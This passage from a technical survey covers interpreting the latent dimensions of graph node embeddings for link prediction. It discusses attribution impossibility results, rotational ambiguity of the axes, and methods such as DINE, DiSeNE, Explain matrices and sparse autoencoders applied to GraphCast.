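Some of the most popular feature attribution methods are not guaranteed to show how the output would respond if a feature changed, let alone what a latent dimension means. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are linear and have the completeness property of integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

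The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small interval that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for every attribution and every behaviour inside the interval, there is a model that has both. Suppose a model has one feature with a value of 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(1)-f(0)$. One model rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising. Another climbs to 1.2 at $x=0.8$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both get an attribution of 1, but increasing the feature raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. If a user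 has to tell such models apart from attributions alone, then in the worst case

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is what random guessing achieves.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, because worst cases might be rare. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

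For link prediction, the theorem is a good reason not to infer from a node feature's SHAP value that raising the feature would make a link more likely. It is less relevant to edges, because an edge is either present or absent and has no interval of nearby values, and a leave-one-out score directly measures the effect of removing it. It is also less relevant to latent dimensions, because the dot product is a sum of products and Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models. So the theorem can't explain why latent dimensions lack a meaning, since we can know exactly how a dimension affects a score and still not know what it stands for.

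Later work studies what would make local explanations more useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be by more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small, and SHAP values become informative when the user knows that the tree is shallow. An explanation can also become informative if it holds for a region around the input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions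 to groups can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such a change 92% of the time. Doing the same for ten features together takes about 20,000 trials.

### Turning the axes

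The most serious obstacle is specific to latent dimensions. Let $Q$ be a matrix that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. If we apply it to every node embedding, then

$$(Qz_u)\cdot(Qz_v) = z_u^\top Q^\top Q\, z_v = z_u\cdot z_v$$

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product and every predicted probability the same, but it changes the coordinates and therefore how much each dimension contributes to each score. For example, rotating the toy graph's embeddings by 45 degrees changes a from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41) and b from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

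| Edge | Score | Products before the turn | Products after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| a–x | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
| a–y | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 2 |
| a–z | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |

Dimension 1 supplies the whole score of a–b before the turn, and dimension 2 supplies it afterward. The explanation subgraphs change too. Before the turn, both DINE and DiSeNE assign a–x to dimension 1 and a–y to dimension 2. Afterward, DINE assigns all three recorded edges to dimension 2, while DiSeNE's scores are all zero, so both of its subgraphs are empty.

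The training loss is the same for both versions because it depends only on the dot products. A penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors is also the same, since turning preserves length. So no set of predictions, however large, can determine what a dimension means. Attributions to input edges, however, are the same whichever way the axes point. For example, deleting a–x lowers the score of a–b from 1 to 0.75 in both versions.

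The same ambiguity arises in the random dot product graph, a model that Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues (2017) survey in *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs*. Each node has a hidden position, and an edge appears with a probability equal to the dot product of its endpoints' positions. *Optimal Bayesian Estimation for Random Dot Product Graphs* (2019) points out that even the exact distribution of the graph determines the positions only up to a rotation or reflection, so anyone comparing an estimate with the true positions must first rotate or reflect it to align the two. The distribution doesn't determine the number of dimensions either, because positions with more dimensions can produce the same distribution.

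*A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017) remarks that the ambiguity often doesn't matter, because the distances between nodes stay the same. This is true for someone who wants to cluster the nodes, but not for someone who wants to interpret a single coordinate. (In the paper's generalised model, which subtracts some of the products instead of adding them, even the distances can change.)

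Retraining can also change attributions to ordinary features. In an example from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP ranks income as the top driver of a model's predictions in about half of 20 retrainings, and a correlated feature in the other half. Income keeps its meaning across these runs, but dimension 17 of a DeepWalk embedding table may be unrelated to dimension 17 after retraining.

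### What can fix the axes

A training method can break the symmetry by treating the coordinate axes differently from other directions, for example by requiring all coordinates to be non-negative. This requirement rules out the 45-degree turn, which gives node y a first coordinate of −0.71, but it doesn't rule out every turn. In the toy graph, we can still turn the embeddings by up to 18.4 degrees in the same direction before y's first coordinate becomes negative. The full 18.4-degree turn lowers the contribution of dimension 1 to a–b from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the score unchanged. If some node lay exactly on each axis, the only way left to change the embeddings without changing the scores would be to reorder the dimensions.

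A sparsity penalty on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values also depends on the axes. For the five toy embeddings, the 45-degree turn reduces the sum from 9 to 8.49, the lowest value any turn can give. The penalty therefore favours a turn that non-negativity rules out. Both constraints narrow down the axes, but they lead to different axes for the same predictions, so fixing the axes is not enough to make them meaningful.

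Non-linear functions that act on each coordinate separately break the symmetry inside a GNN. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise first and rotate it back afterward, we get (1, −1). If the last layer ends with a trained matrix and no such function, however, we can still rotate the final embeddings freely by multiplying that matrix by $Q$. In DistMult, the separate weight that each relation gives to each dimension also breaks the symmetry. If all of a relation's weights differ, only reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs keeps the decoder in its original form.

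The best case for meaningful axes comes from psychology. Since the 1930s, psychologists have summarised test results with a few factors and then rotated them, often with a method called Varimax, to make them easier to interpret. Critics objected that all rotations fit the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply that this is true only if the factors are Gaussian. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, rotating them changes their joint distribution, so the data contain evidence about where the axes lie.

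Varimax is a method for finding the rotation that concentrates the large values in as few entries as possible. Rohe and Zeng prove that it recovers the original factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and leptokurtic, which roughly means that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. A factor that is zero for more than five sixths of the nodes is always leptokurtic. For example, a column that marks membership in one of seven equal-sized blocks is zero for six sevenths of the nodes, and their results cover stochastic block models.

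The evidence becomes weaker as the factors become more Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sufficient amount of data for recovery, which grows without limit as the kurtosis approaches 3. Varimax also relies on the pattern of values across all the nodes, and we can't tell from the two embeddings of a single edge whether a factor is sparse.

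### Why independence is not enough

Researchers call an embedding disentangled if each dimension captures a separate factor of variation in the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

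The theorem assumes that the hidden variables $z$ are independent, so their density is $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. With two or more variables, there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. If one model generates the data from $z$, another can generate the same data from $f(z)$. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two models, so its result must be entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $f(z)$.

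A rotation is enough for Gaussian variables, but for other distributions $f$ can be nonlinear. For example, we can convert two independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1, to standard Gaussians, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The new variables are again independent and uniform, but the point (0.50, 0.84) has moved to (0.24, 0.76).

This doesn't contradict Rohe and Zeng, who assume that the factors combine linearly, because transforming the space nonlinearly would break that assumption. A fixed dot-product decoder also rules out most of these functions, because they would change the scores. If the node embeddings span all the dimensions, only rotations and reflections preserve every dot product, including that of each embedding with itself. The theorem therefore matters more for models with flexible decoders than for DeepWalk.

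Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit, so they tested six methods in practice, training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the strength of the penalties seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Images are not graphs, but these results are a reason not to assume that an objective that encourages independent dimensions has found the right ones.

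### One dimension can serve unrelated edges

Suppose a graph has two groups of nodes and no edges between them. An ideal embedding could place every node of one group at (2, 0) and every node of the other at (0, 2), so that each dimension represents one group. Rotating this embedding by 45 degrees moves the groups to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). Each dimension now contributes 2 to every edge in either group, because the product of two negative coordinates is also positive. The explanation of an edge is therefore the same in both groups, and it doesn't show that each dimension contributes to edges in both.

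Piaggesi and colleagues observed something like this in a trained model. They generated a graph of 80 nodes divided into eight tightly linked groups and trained an eight-dimensional DeepWalk embedding on it. Each group could have had its own dimension, but most dimensions did not match any single group.

If there are more groups than dimensions, no choice of axes can give each group its own dimension. For example, three groups can sit at equal angles in two dimensions, with embeddings of length 2. If the first group lies on the first axis, dimension 1 contributes 4 to edges within that group and 1 to edges within each of the other two, while dimension 2 contributes 0, 3 and 3. Someone who looked at a single edge within the second group might conclude that dimension 2 stands for that group, and would have to look at edges within the third group to discover the mistake.

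### What many local explanations can show

Collecting explanations from many edges would reveal such mistakes, and aggregation of this kind works well in other fields. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among its features. Its Shapley values use the function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

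where $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the correct answer, $f_S$ is the model with access only to the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average prediction. Like other Shapley values of the loss, these are averages of local scores. For an embedding, they would show how much the predictor's accuracy depends on dimension 17.

An average doesn't show where a dimension matters. A dimension that contributes 2 to one edge in a hundred has the same average contribution as one that contributes 0.02 to every edge, although the first may represent a small community and the second may have no particular meaning. SAGE values also depend on the choice of axes. They stay the same when a single feature is replaced with a reversible function of it, such as gene counts with their logarithms, but a rotation mixes features and can change the values. In the toy graph, the 45-degree rotation changes the average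 products over the recorded edges from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) finds global patterns using only local explanations, and it keeps more of the detail by plotting them together. One of its models predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to the final stage. Plotting each patient's systolic blood pressure against its contribution to the prediction shows that the risk starts to rise at about 125. In a mortality model built from data on 14,407 people, the same kind of plot shows that high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more when it starts early in life.

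*Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* brings this approach to graphs. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025) divide the range of a node feature into intervals. For each interval $h$, they take $m$ nodes whose values lie in it, move the feature from the lower end to the upper end, and record the change in each node's link probability with $k$ other nodes. The curve adds up the average changes:

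$$\hat g(x) = \sum_{h \text{ up to } x} \frac{1}{km}\sum_{u}\sum_{v \text{ in } h}\Bigl[f(v_h^{\text{upper}},u)-f(v_h^{\text{lower}},u)\Bigr]$$

Changing the nodes together is faster than changing them one at a time, but it lets their messages affect one another. On artificial graphs, the faster method's error grew with the number of nodes changed. On real graphs, its curves were noisier but mostly not significantly different from the exact ones.

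In a network of 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence, the predicted probability of a citation rose with the share of authors from large technology companies. In a network of blood vessels from a mouse brain, a GCN predicted more links at higher vertical positions, while a graph attention network predicted fewer, although the two models were about equally accurate. Kaczyńska and colleagues stress that these patterns describe what a model has learned, which may differ from how the world works.

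These plots are informative because blood pressure, employer and vertical position already have a meaning. Lundberg and colleagues describe their data as the kind in which features are "individually meaningful". If we apply the same tools to a latent dimension, we mostly recover the formula of the decoder. Plotting $z_{u,d}$ against its contribution $z_{u,d}\,z_{v,d}$ gives a straight line for each partner $v$, with a slope of $z_{v,d}$. The accumulated effect on the dot product is also a straight line, with a slope equal to the partners' average value in that dimension. For node b and its four possible partners, the average slopes in the two dimensions are 1 and 1 before the 45-degree turn and 0 and 1.41 after it.

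Aggregated scores can also miss a dimension that matters. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point where data can occur. SHAP can miss the feature because it also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where the model's output can cancel the feature's effect. They prove that a feature is safe to discard if its SHAP values are zero on every combination of values that the features can take individually. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores.

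The turned toy graph has a similar problem for a different reason. Dimension 1 has a product of 0 on every recorded edge, so its DiSeNE scores are all zero. But it contributes −0.5 to the score of the pair x–y, which has no recorded edge. Without dimension 1, that score would rise from 1.5 to 2, the same score as the recorded edges. Someone who averaged DiSeNE scores over recorded edges would therefore discard the only dimension that distinguishes x–y from those edges.

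### A list of edges is not yet a concept

With suitable reference pairs, aggregation can show where a dimension matters, how much and in which direction. If training has also fixed the axes, the resulting explanation subgraph is a stable property of the model, but someone still has to work out what its edges have in common.

In the original toy graph, the explanation subgraph of dimension 1 contains only a–x. This fits the description "edges that involve x", but also "edges to nodes with more of the first feature than the second". If a gets a new neighbour with features (0.8, 0.2), the new edge fits only the second description. We can compute a score from the embedding to decide whether the edge belongs, but a person who understood the dimension could answer without running the model. Similarly, a pharmacologist given a list of 900 interactions couldn't tell from the list alone whether the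 same liver enzyme breaks down the drugs or the same laboratory happened to test them.

Piaggesi and colleagues define the "meaning" of a dimension as its explanation subgraph, but they separately require the subgraph to be comprehensible, which means that it corresponds to something people recognise. They choose communities, or groups of densely linked nodes, for this role. In the DiSeNE paper, they describe a similar tradition in which each coordinate of a non-negative embedding measures how strongly a node belongs to a cluster. The meaning then comes from the assumption that communities are the right concepts for the graph.

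That is often reasonable for social networks and for proteins that work together, but less so for the node2vec embedding of *Les Misérables* that grouped characters by role. A dimension that stood for "connects two subplots" would have a simple meaning, but its edges would be scattered over several communities, so it would be rated as hard to interpret if compared with communities.

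## What can give a latent dimension a meaning?

People can make sense of a latent dimension if it matches something they already recognise, such as a group of friends, a node's number of neighbours or a hurricane. To get such matches, some researchers modify a trained embedding and others train a new one. Researchers can also compare coordinates with known properties of nodes, or split node vectors into a larger set of features. A match is informative only if it is better than chance, and it helps to explain predictions only if the model uses the dimension as the match suggests.

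### Rewriting a finished embedding

DINE starts from an embedding that someone has already trained, such as DeepWalk's, and passes it through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. The autoencoder has one hidden layer:

$$h(v)=\sigma(W_0 z_v+b_0),\qquad \tilde z_v=W_1 h(v)+b_1$$

The sigmoid keeps every hidden value between 0 and 1. Training brings the output $\tilde z_v$ close to the original vector $z_v$, and the hidden vector $h(v)$ then becomes the node's new embedding.

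Reconstruction alone would leave the hidden coordinates as hard to interpret as the old ones, so Piaggesi and colleagues add two losses. Both rely on the approximate utility of a dimension for an edge, which is the product of the two nodes' values divided by the number of dimensions $K$. Adding this up over all pairs that include node $v$ gives

$$P_{d,v}=\frac{1}{K}\,h_d(v)\sum_u h_d(u)$$

The orthogonality loss compares $PP^\top$ with the identity matrix, after scaling both to the same overall size. An off-diagonal entry of $PP^\top$ is large when the same nodes have high values in two dimensions. Since no value is negative, the entry is zero only if no node has a positive value in both, so the loss favors dimensions that have their high values on different nodes. It also discourages overlaps that may be real, since someone with two circles of friends ought to have high values in two dimensions.

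A single dimension could take over the whole graph and leave the others nearly empty. The size loss prevents this. If $q_d$ is dimension $d$'s share of the total utility, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{size}=\log K+\sum_d q_d\log q_d$$

which is 0 when all shares are equal and $\log K$ when one dimension has everything.

To test the result, Piaggesi and colleagues compare each dimension's explanation subgraph with communities found by the Louvain algorithm, which groups nodes so that most edges fall within groups. Precision is the share of the subgraph's edges that belong to a community, and recall is the share of the community's edges that the subgraph contains. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, if 80 of a subgraph's 100 edges belong to a community of 160 edges, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Each dimension's score is its F1 with the community it matches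 best. (Edges between two communities form a class of their own for that pair.)

| Embedding | Citeseer | PubMed | Blog | Flickr | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, up to 128 dimensions | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.432 | 0.499 | 0.445 |
| DeepWalk, up to 512 dimensions | 0.491 | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.469 | 0.496 |
| GEMSEC | 0.446 | 0.431 | 0.392 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| DeepWalk with SPINE | 0.543 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.703 | 0.611 |
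| DeepWalk with DINE | 0.641 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

DINE raised DeepWalk's score on all five graphs, including from 0.433 to 0.641 on Citeseer, a citation network. But DINE could start from DeepWalk vectors with up to 512 dimensions, and DeepWalk itself reached 0.491 at those sizes, so a fairer estimate of the gain on Citeseer is 0.15. DINE also lowered the score of a graph auto-encoder on Flickr, from 0.625 to 0.595.

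GEMSEC learns node vectors and clusters of nodes together, yet its score is close to DeepWalk's. An embedding can place each community in its own region of space without aligning those regions with the axes, which DINE's losses act on directly.

SPINE, an autoencoder that forces most hidden values to zero, matched communities better than DINE on three of the five graphs, but it worsened link prediction more than DINE did. On PubMed, the chance of ranking a true edge above a false one was 0.965 for DeepWalk, 0.933 with DINE and 0.902 with SPINE.

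On Flickr, DINE raised that chance from 0.656 to 0.759. This improvement means that the rewritten embedding makes different predictions from the original DeepWalk embedding, so a user who asks why DeepWalk predicted an edge gets an explanation of the rewritten embedding instead.

DINE's subgraphs are also smaller. The sparsity score is the entropy of an explanation subgraph divided by $\log|E|$, which simplifies to $\log|E_d|/\log|E|$ because every edge in the subgraph counts equally. On Citeseer, which has 3,668 edges, DINE lowered the score from 0.778 to 0.630, which corresponds to a typical subgraph of about 180 edges instead of about 590.

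### How much of the match is chance?

A random set of edges also matches communities to some extent. If a community holds a share $p$ of all edges and we pick half of the edges at random, precision is $p$ and recall is one half, so

$$F1=\frac{p}{p+0.5}$$

For a community with 30% of the edges, a random half of the edges would score 0.375, not far below DeepWalk's 0.433 on Citeseer. A dimension whose subgraph is the entire graph would score 0.46. But Citeseer has 35 communities, and if they were equally large, a random half would score only 0.05. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the community sizes.

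Chance is less likely to explain DINE's scores than DeepWalk's, because small random subgraphs match communities poorly. For a random share $q$ of the edges, the formula becomes $2pq/(p+q)$. Subgraphs of 180 and 590 edges contain about 5% and 16% of Citeseer's edges, so random subgraphs of those sizes would score about 0.09 and 0.21 against a community with 30% of the edges.

DINE's evaluation also averages only the top-ranked dimensions, adding them in order of score until their subgraphs cover 90% of the edges. Piaggesi and colleagues do this to avoid noise from unimportant dimensions, but an embedding with large subgraphs needs very few dimensions to reach 90%. If each subgraph held a random half of the edges, four would usually be enough, whereas it would take about 22 if each held a random tenth. The rule inflates every method's scores, probably DeepWalk's more than DINE's. When Piaggesi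 and colleagues average over all 128 dimensions in their later DiSeNE paper, DINE still raises DeepWalk's score on Cora from 0.363 to 0.511.

A harder objection is that the method and the test share an assumption. DINE rewards dimensions that cover separate parts of the graph, and its orthogonality loss was inspired by graph clustering. Louvain also divides the graph into separate parts. Agreement between them shows that DINE works as designed, but two clustering methods can agree on groups that mean nothing to a sociologist. Piaggesi and colleagues used Louvain's communities instead of recorded labels, such as a paper's subject, because other researchers had criticised treating such labels as a graph's true structure. That criticism is a fair reason to distrust the labels, but it doesn't show that Louvain's communities are correct.

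Artificial graphs avoid this problem because their groups are known. DINE's dimensions matched individual groups on the graph of eight tightly linked groups, where most DeepWalk dimensions matched no single group.

### Training the dimensions to be separate

DiSeNE builds the separation into training instead of modifying a finished embedding. *Disentangled & Self-Explainable Node Embeddings (DiSeNE)*, an online introduction to the method, justifies this on the grounds that an ordinary GNN mixes graph structure with node features. Many combinations of the two can then produce the same prediction, so an explainer applied after training could return any of several plausible explanations.

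DiSeNE's encoder is either a fully connected layer or a graph convolution, followed by a linear map and a non-linear function. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{rw}+\sum_{d\neq l}\cos(F_d,F_l)+\lambda\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log K}\right)$$

The first is a random-walk loss like DeepWalk's. In the second, $F_d$ lists, for each node, the total of dimension $d$'s attribution scores on pairs that include that node. Two dimensions that matter for the same nodes have similar lists, so the loss penalises them. The third uses $\mathcal{H}$, the entropy of the dimensions' shares of all embedding values, to keep any dimension from becoming empty.

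To save computation, Piaggesi and colleagues leave out the average that DiSeNE's attribution score subtracts. The list $F_d$ is then the embedding's column $d$ multiplied by a constant, and cosines ignore constants, so the loss simply penalises similar columns. (They justify the shortcut by assuming far more edges than nodes. But the omitted term contains an average over edges, which doesn't shrink as edges are added, so the shortcut really is a different loss.)

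Unlike the dot products, the simplified loss depends on the direction of the axes. In the five-node toy graph, the 18.4-degree turn from the earlier example lowers the cosine between the two columns from 0.70 to 0.66. DiSeNE's simplified loss would therefore be lower with the turned axes.

The table gives the F1 match with Louvain communities, averaged over all 128 dimensions, followed by link-prediction accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The DiSeNE figures are for the version with a graph convolution.

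| Embedding | Match, Cora | Match, Wiki | Match, Facebook | Match, proteins | Links, Cora | Links, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.281 | 0.892 | 0.794 |
| DeepWalk with DINE | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.813 | 0.569 | 0.896 | 0.817 |
| DiSeNE | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.515 | 0.885 | 0.913 |

DiSeNE matches communities much better than DINE on three of the graphs, with little loss of accuracy on Cora. But on the protein interaction network, DiSeNE scores 0.515 and DINE scores 0.569. The version of DiSeNE with a fully connected layer scores only 0.484. Piaggesi and colleagues see room for improvement here but don't explain the result. Neighbours of the same protein are seldom linked to each other in this network, so its communities may be less distinct. A biologist might still choose DiSeNE, because it predicts missing protein interactions far better than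 DeepWalk with DINE.

DiSeNE's high average F1 on the Facebook graph, 0.967, doesn't guarantee that each dimension stands for something different. Louvain finds 16 communities in that graph, and DiSeNE has 128 dimensions. To reach that average, many dimensions must match the same community almost perfectly, unless some of them match the edges between a pair of communities.

Piaggesi and colleagues also test whether the size of a node's value in a dimension is meaningful. They correlate each dimension's values with the nodes' closeness to that dimension's explanation subgraph, and divide the result by the average correlation for mismatched dimensions and subgraphs. A ratio of 1 means that a dimension's values correlate no more strongly with closeness to its own subgraph than with closeness to another dimension's. On Cora, the ratio is 1.08 for DeepWalk, 1.79 for DeepWalk with DINE and 5.30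 for DiSeNE. A high value in a DiSeNE dimension thus usually means that the node is in or near that dimension's subgraph.

### The same SHAP procedure with different embeddings

If the dimensions have recognisable subgraphs, then a list of the most important dimensions for a prediction becomes something a person can read. Piaggesi and colleagues test this with a measure they call plausibility, on artificial graphs that contain 32 cliques of ten nodes. (In a clique, every node is linked to every other.) For link prediction, the test has four steps:

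1. Hide a tenth of the edges and train the embedding on the rest.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict links from the embeddings of the two nodes.
3. Use SHAP to score each dimension's contribution to each prediction. The pairs with positive scores give each dimension a subgraph.
4. For a hidden edge inside a clique, calculate the F1 match between each dimension's subgraph and that clique, and average the matches with the positive SHAP scores as weights.

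For example, if two dimensions have SHAP scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and their subgraphs match the clique with F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the plausibility is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. A dimension that matches nothing lowers the score noticeably only if it is important.

The table shows the results for links and for a second task, predicting whether a node belongs to a clique. The last two graphs attach the cliques to a larger random graph. One uses a Barabási–Albert graph, in which each added node is more likely to link to well-connected nodes, and the other uses an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which nodes are linked uniformly at random. The DiSeNE results are for the version with a fully connected layer.

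| Graph and task | DeepWalk | DeepWalk with DINE | DiSeNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques, links | 0.234 | 0.943 | 0.973 |
| Stochastic block model, links | 0.189 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Cliques on a Barabási–Albert graph, links | 0.173 | 0.744 | 0.943 |
| Cliques on an Erdős–Rényi graph, links | 0.153 | 0.722 | 0.898 |
| Cliques on a Barabási–Albert graph, nodes | 0.146 | 0.320 | 0.820 |
| Cliques on an Erdős–Rényi graph, nodes | 0.141 | 0.325 | 0.791 |

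On the ring of cliques, the same SHAP procedure scores 0.234 with DeepWalk and 0.973 with DiSeNE. With DeepWalk, SHAP can correctly identify the dimension that mattered most, but that dimension's subgraph doesn't resemble the clique that contains the edge, whereas with DiSeNE it usually does. This comparison is the best evidence that a local method can give a readable explanation once the dimensions have labels. The objection to Louvain doesn't apply here, because the cliques were built into the graph. Chance doesn't explain DiSeNE's score either, because each clique holds about 3% of the edges, so a random half of the graph would score below 0.06.

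The test is still favourable to DiSeNE. A clique is the clearest possible community, and each method's score is the best of seven embedding sizes. DINE did almost as well as DiSeNE when the graph consisted only of groups, but much worse at recognising clique members in a graph that, like most real graphs, had a large random part.

### Comparing coordinates with properties of nodes

Communities are the wrong vocabulary for a dimension that represents a role, such as connecting two groups. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, instead describe dimensions with seven properties of nodes. These include a node's degree (its number of neighbours), its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other) and its eccentricity (its distance from the farthest node). For a node $k$ with embedding $z_k$ and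 properties $f_k$, each scaled to between 0 and 1, they calculate an "Explain matrix":

$$E_k=\frac{z_k f_k^\top}{\lVert z_k\rVert\,\lVert f_k\rVert}$$

Each row stands for a dimension and each column for a property. In a 16-dimensional embedding of the karate-club network, degree stood out for both the club's instructor and its president, whose vectors lay close together. For an ordinary student, eccentricity and the average degree of neighbours stood out.

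Such a matrix describes the node better than it describes the dimensions. Every entry is one coordinate times one property, so the properties appear in the same proportions in every row. A single matrix therefore cannot show that dimension 3 represents degree while dimension 5 represents clustering.

In the toy graph, node a has the embedding (1, 1), so both rows of its matrix are identical. Only a comparison across nodes shows that the dimensions differ. Across all five nodes, the first dimension has a correlation of 0 with degree and the second 0.48. Shafi and colleagues acknowledge that describing a large network as a whole would require further analysis of many such matrices.

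Their training method, XM, adds two penalties to an existing embedding method. One favours matrices with few large entries, and the other favours dimensions with different properties. They measure success by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values and a common substitute for its rank. On a network of 986 email users, XM lowered the average norm from about 8 to 1.6 for the embedding method SDNE. Across all their tests, link-prediction accuracy stayed within 2% of the original on average.

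A column of numbers times a row of numbers always has rank one, and rescaling the entries to between 0 and 1 can raise the rank to two at most. So Shafi and colleagues can't be right to infer that two matrices of rank one can now approximate a matrix that previously needed eight. The norm is lower mainly because the entries are smaller. XM's matrices look cleaner, but the norm is poor evidence that any dimension has acquired a meaning.

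The choice of properties also limits what meaning a dimension can be given. Shafi and colleagues use a graph with two cliques joined by a bridge. With properties such as degree and clustering, ordinary members of both cliques get similar explanations. Adding the distance to a chosen node in one clique separates the two groups. So a biologist who leaves out the relevant property will not discover it this way.

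Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, interpret the distances between nodes rather than the dimensions, so their approach gives no single dimension a meaning. They tested four embedding methods on two networks of musical artists from the streaming service Deezer. Distances corresponded best to closeness in the original network when the embedding came from singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix.

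### Splitting vectors into more features than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder doesn't try to give each existing dimension a meaning. It looks for a much larger set of directions, called features, and rebuilds every node vector from a few of them:

$$z_v\approx\sum_j \alpha_{v,j}\,w_j+b$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $\alpha_{v,j}$ is its strength at node $v$, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers developed the technique mainly for language models, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

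In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied it to GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts global weather on a mesh of 40,962 nodes. They trained an autoencoder on the 512-dimensional node embeddings from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers, using 40 years of weather. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any node.

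They then looked for features that matched known weather events, using maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best feature detected cyclones with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single dimension of the original embedding. Only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so random guessing would score close to zero. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because one original dimension already detected them with an F1 of 0.30. For blocking events, in which a weather pattern stays in place for days, no feature scored above 0.1.

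Other features followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data about ice. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that this is only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features showed daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data contain them, so a feature that follows the seasons isn't evidence that the model learned anything. But the trained model's features corresponded more closely to weather patterns, while the random model's mostly marked particular regions.

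Some features followed the structure of GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. Someone who searched only for meteorological labels might mislabel such a feature or leave it unlabeled.

In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) studied a GNN that simulates fluid flowing past a cylinder. They expanded its 128 dimensions to 1,024 features and checked whether the nodes with the strongest features lay where the fluid rotated most. The F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for choosing the nodes with the longest vectors and 0.09 for random nodes. The small lead over vector length makes this weak evidence for the method. The score also combines many features, so it doesn't test the label of any single feature.

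Neither model predicts links, and a dot product makes features harder to use. Leaving out the constant $b$, the score of an edge becomes

$$z_u\cdot z_v\approx\sum_j\sum_k \alpha_{u,j}\,\alpha_{v,k}\,(w_j\cdot w_k)$$

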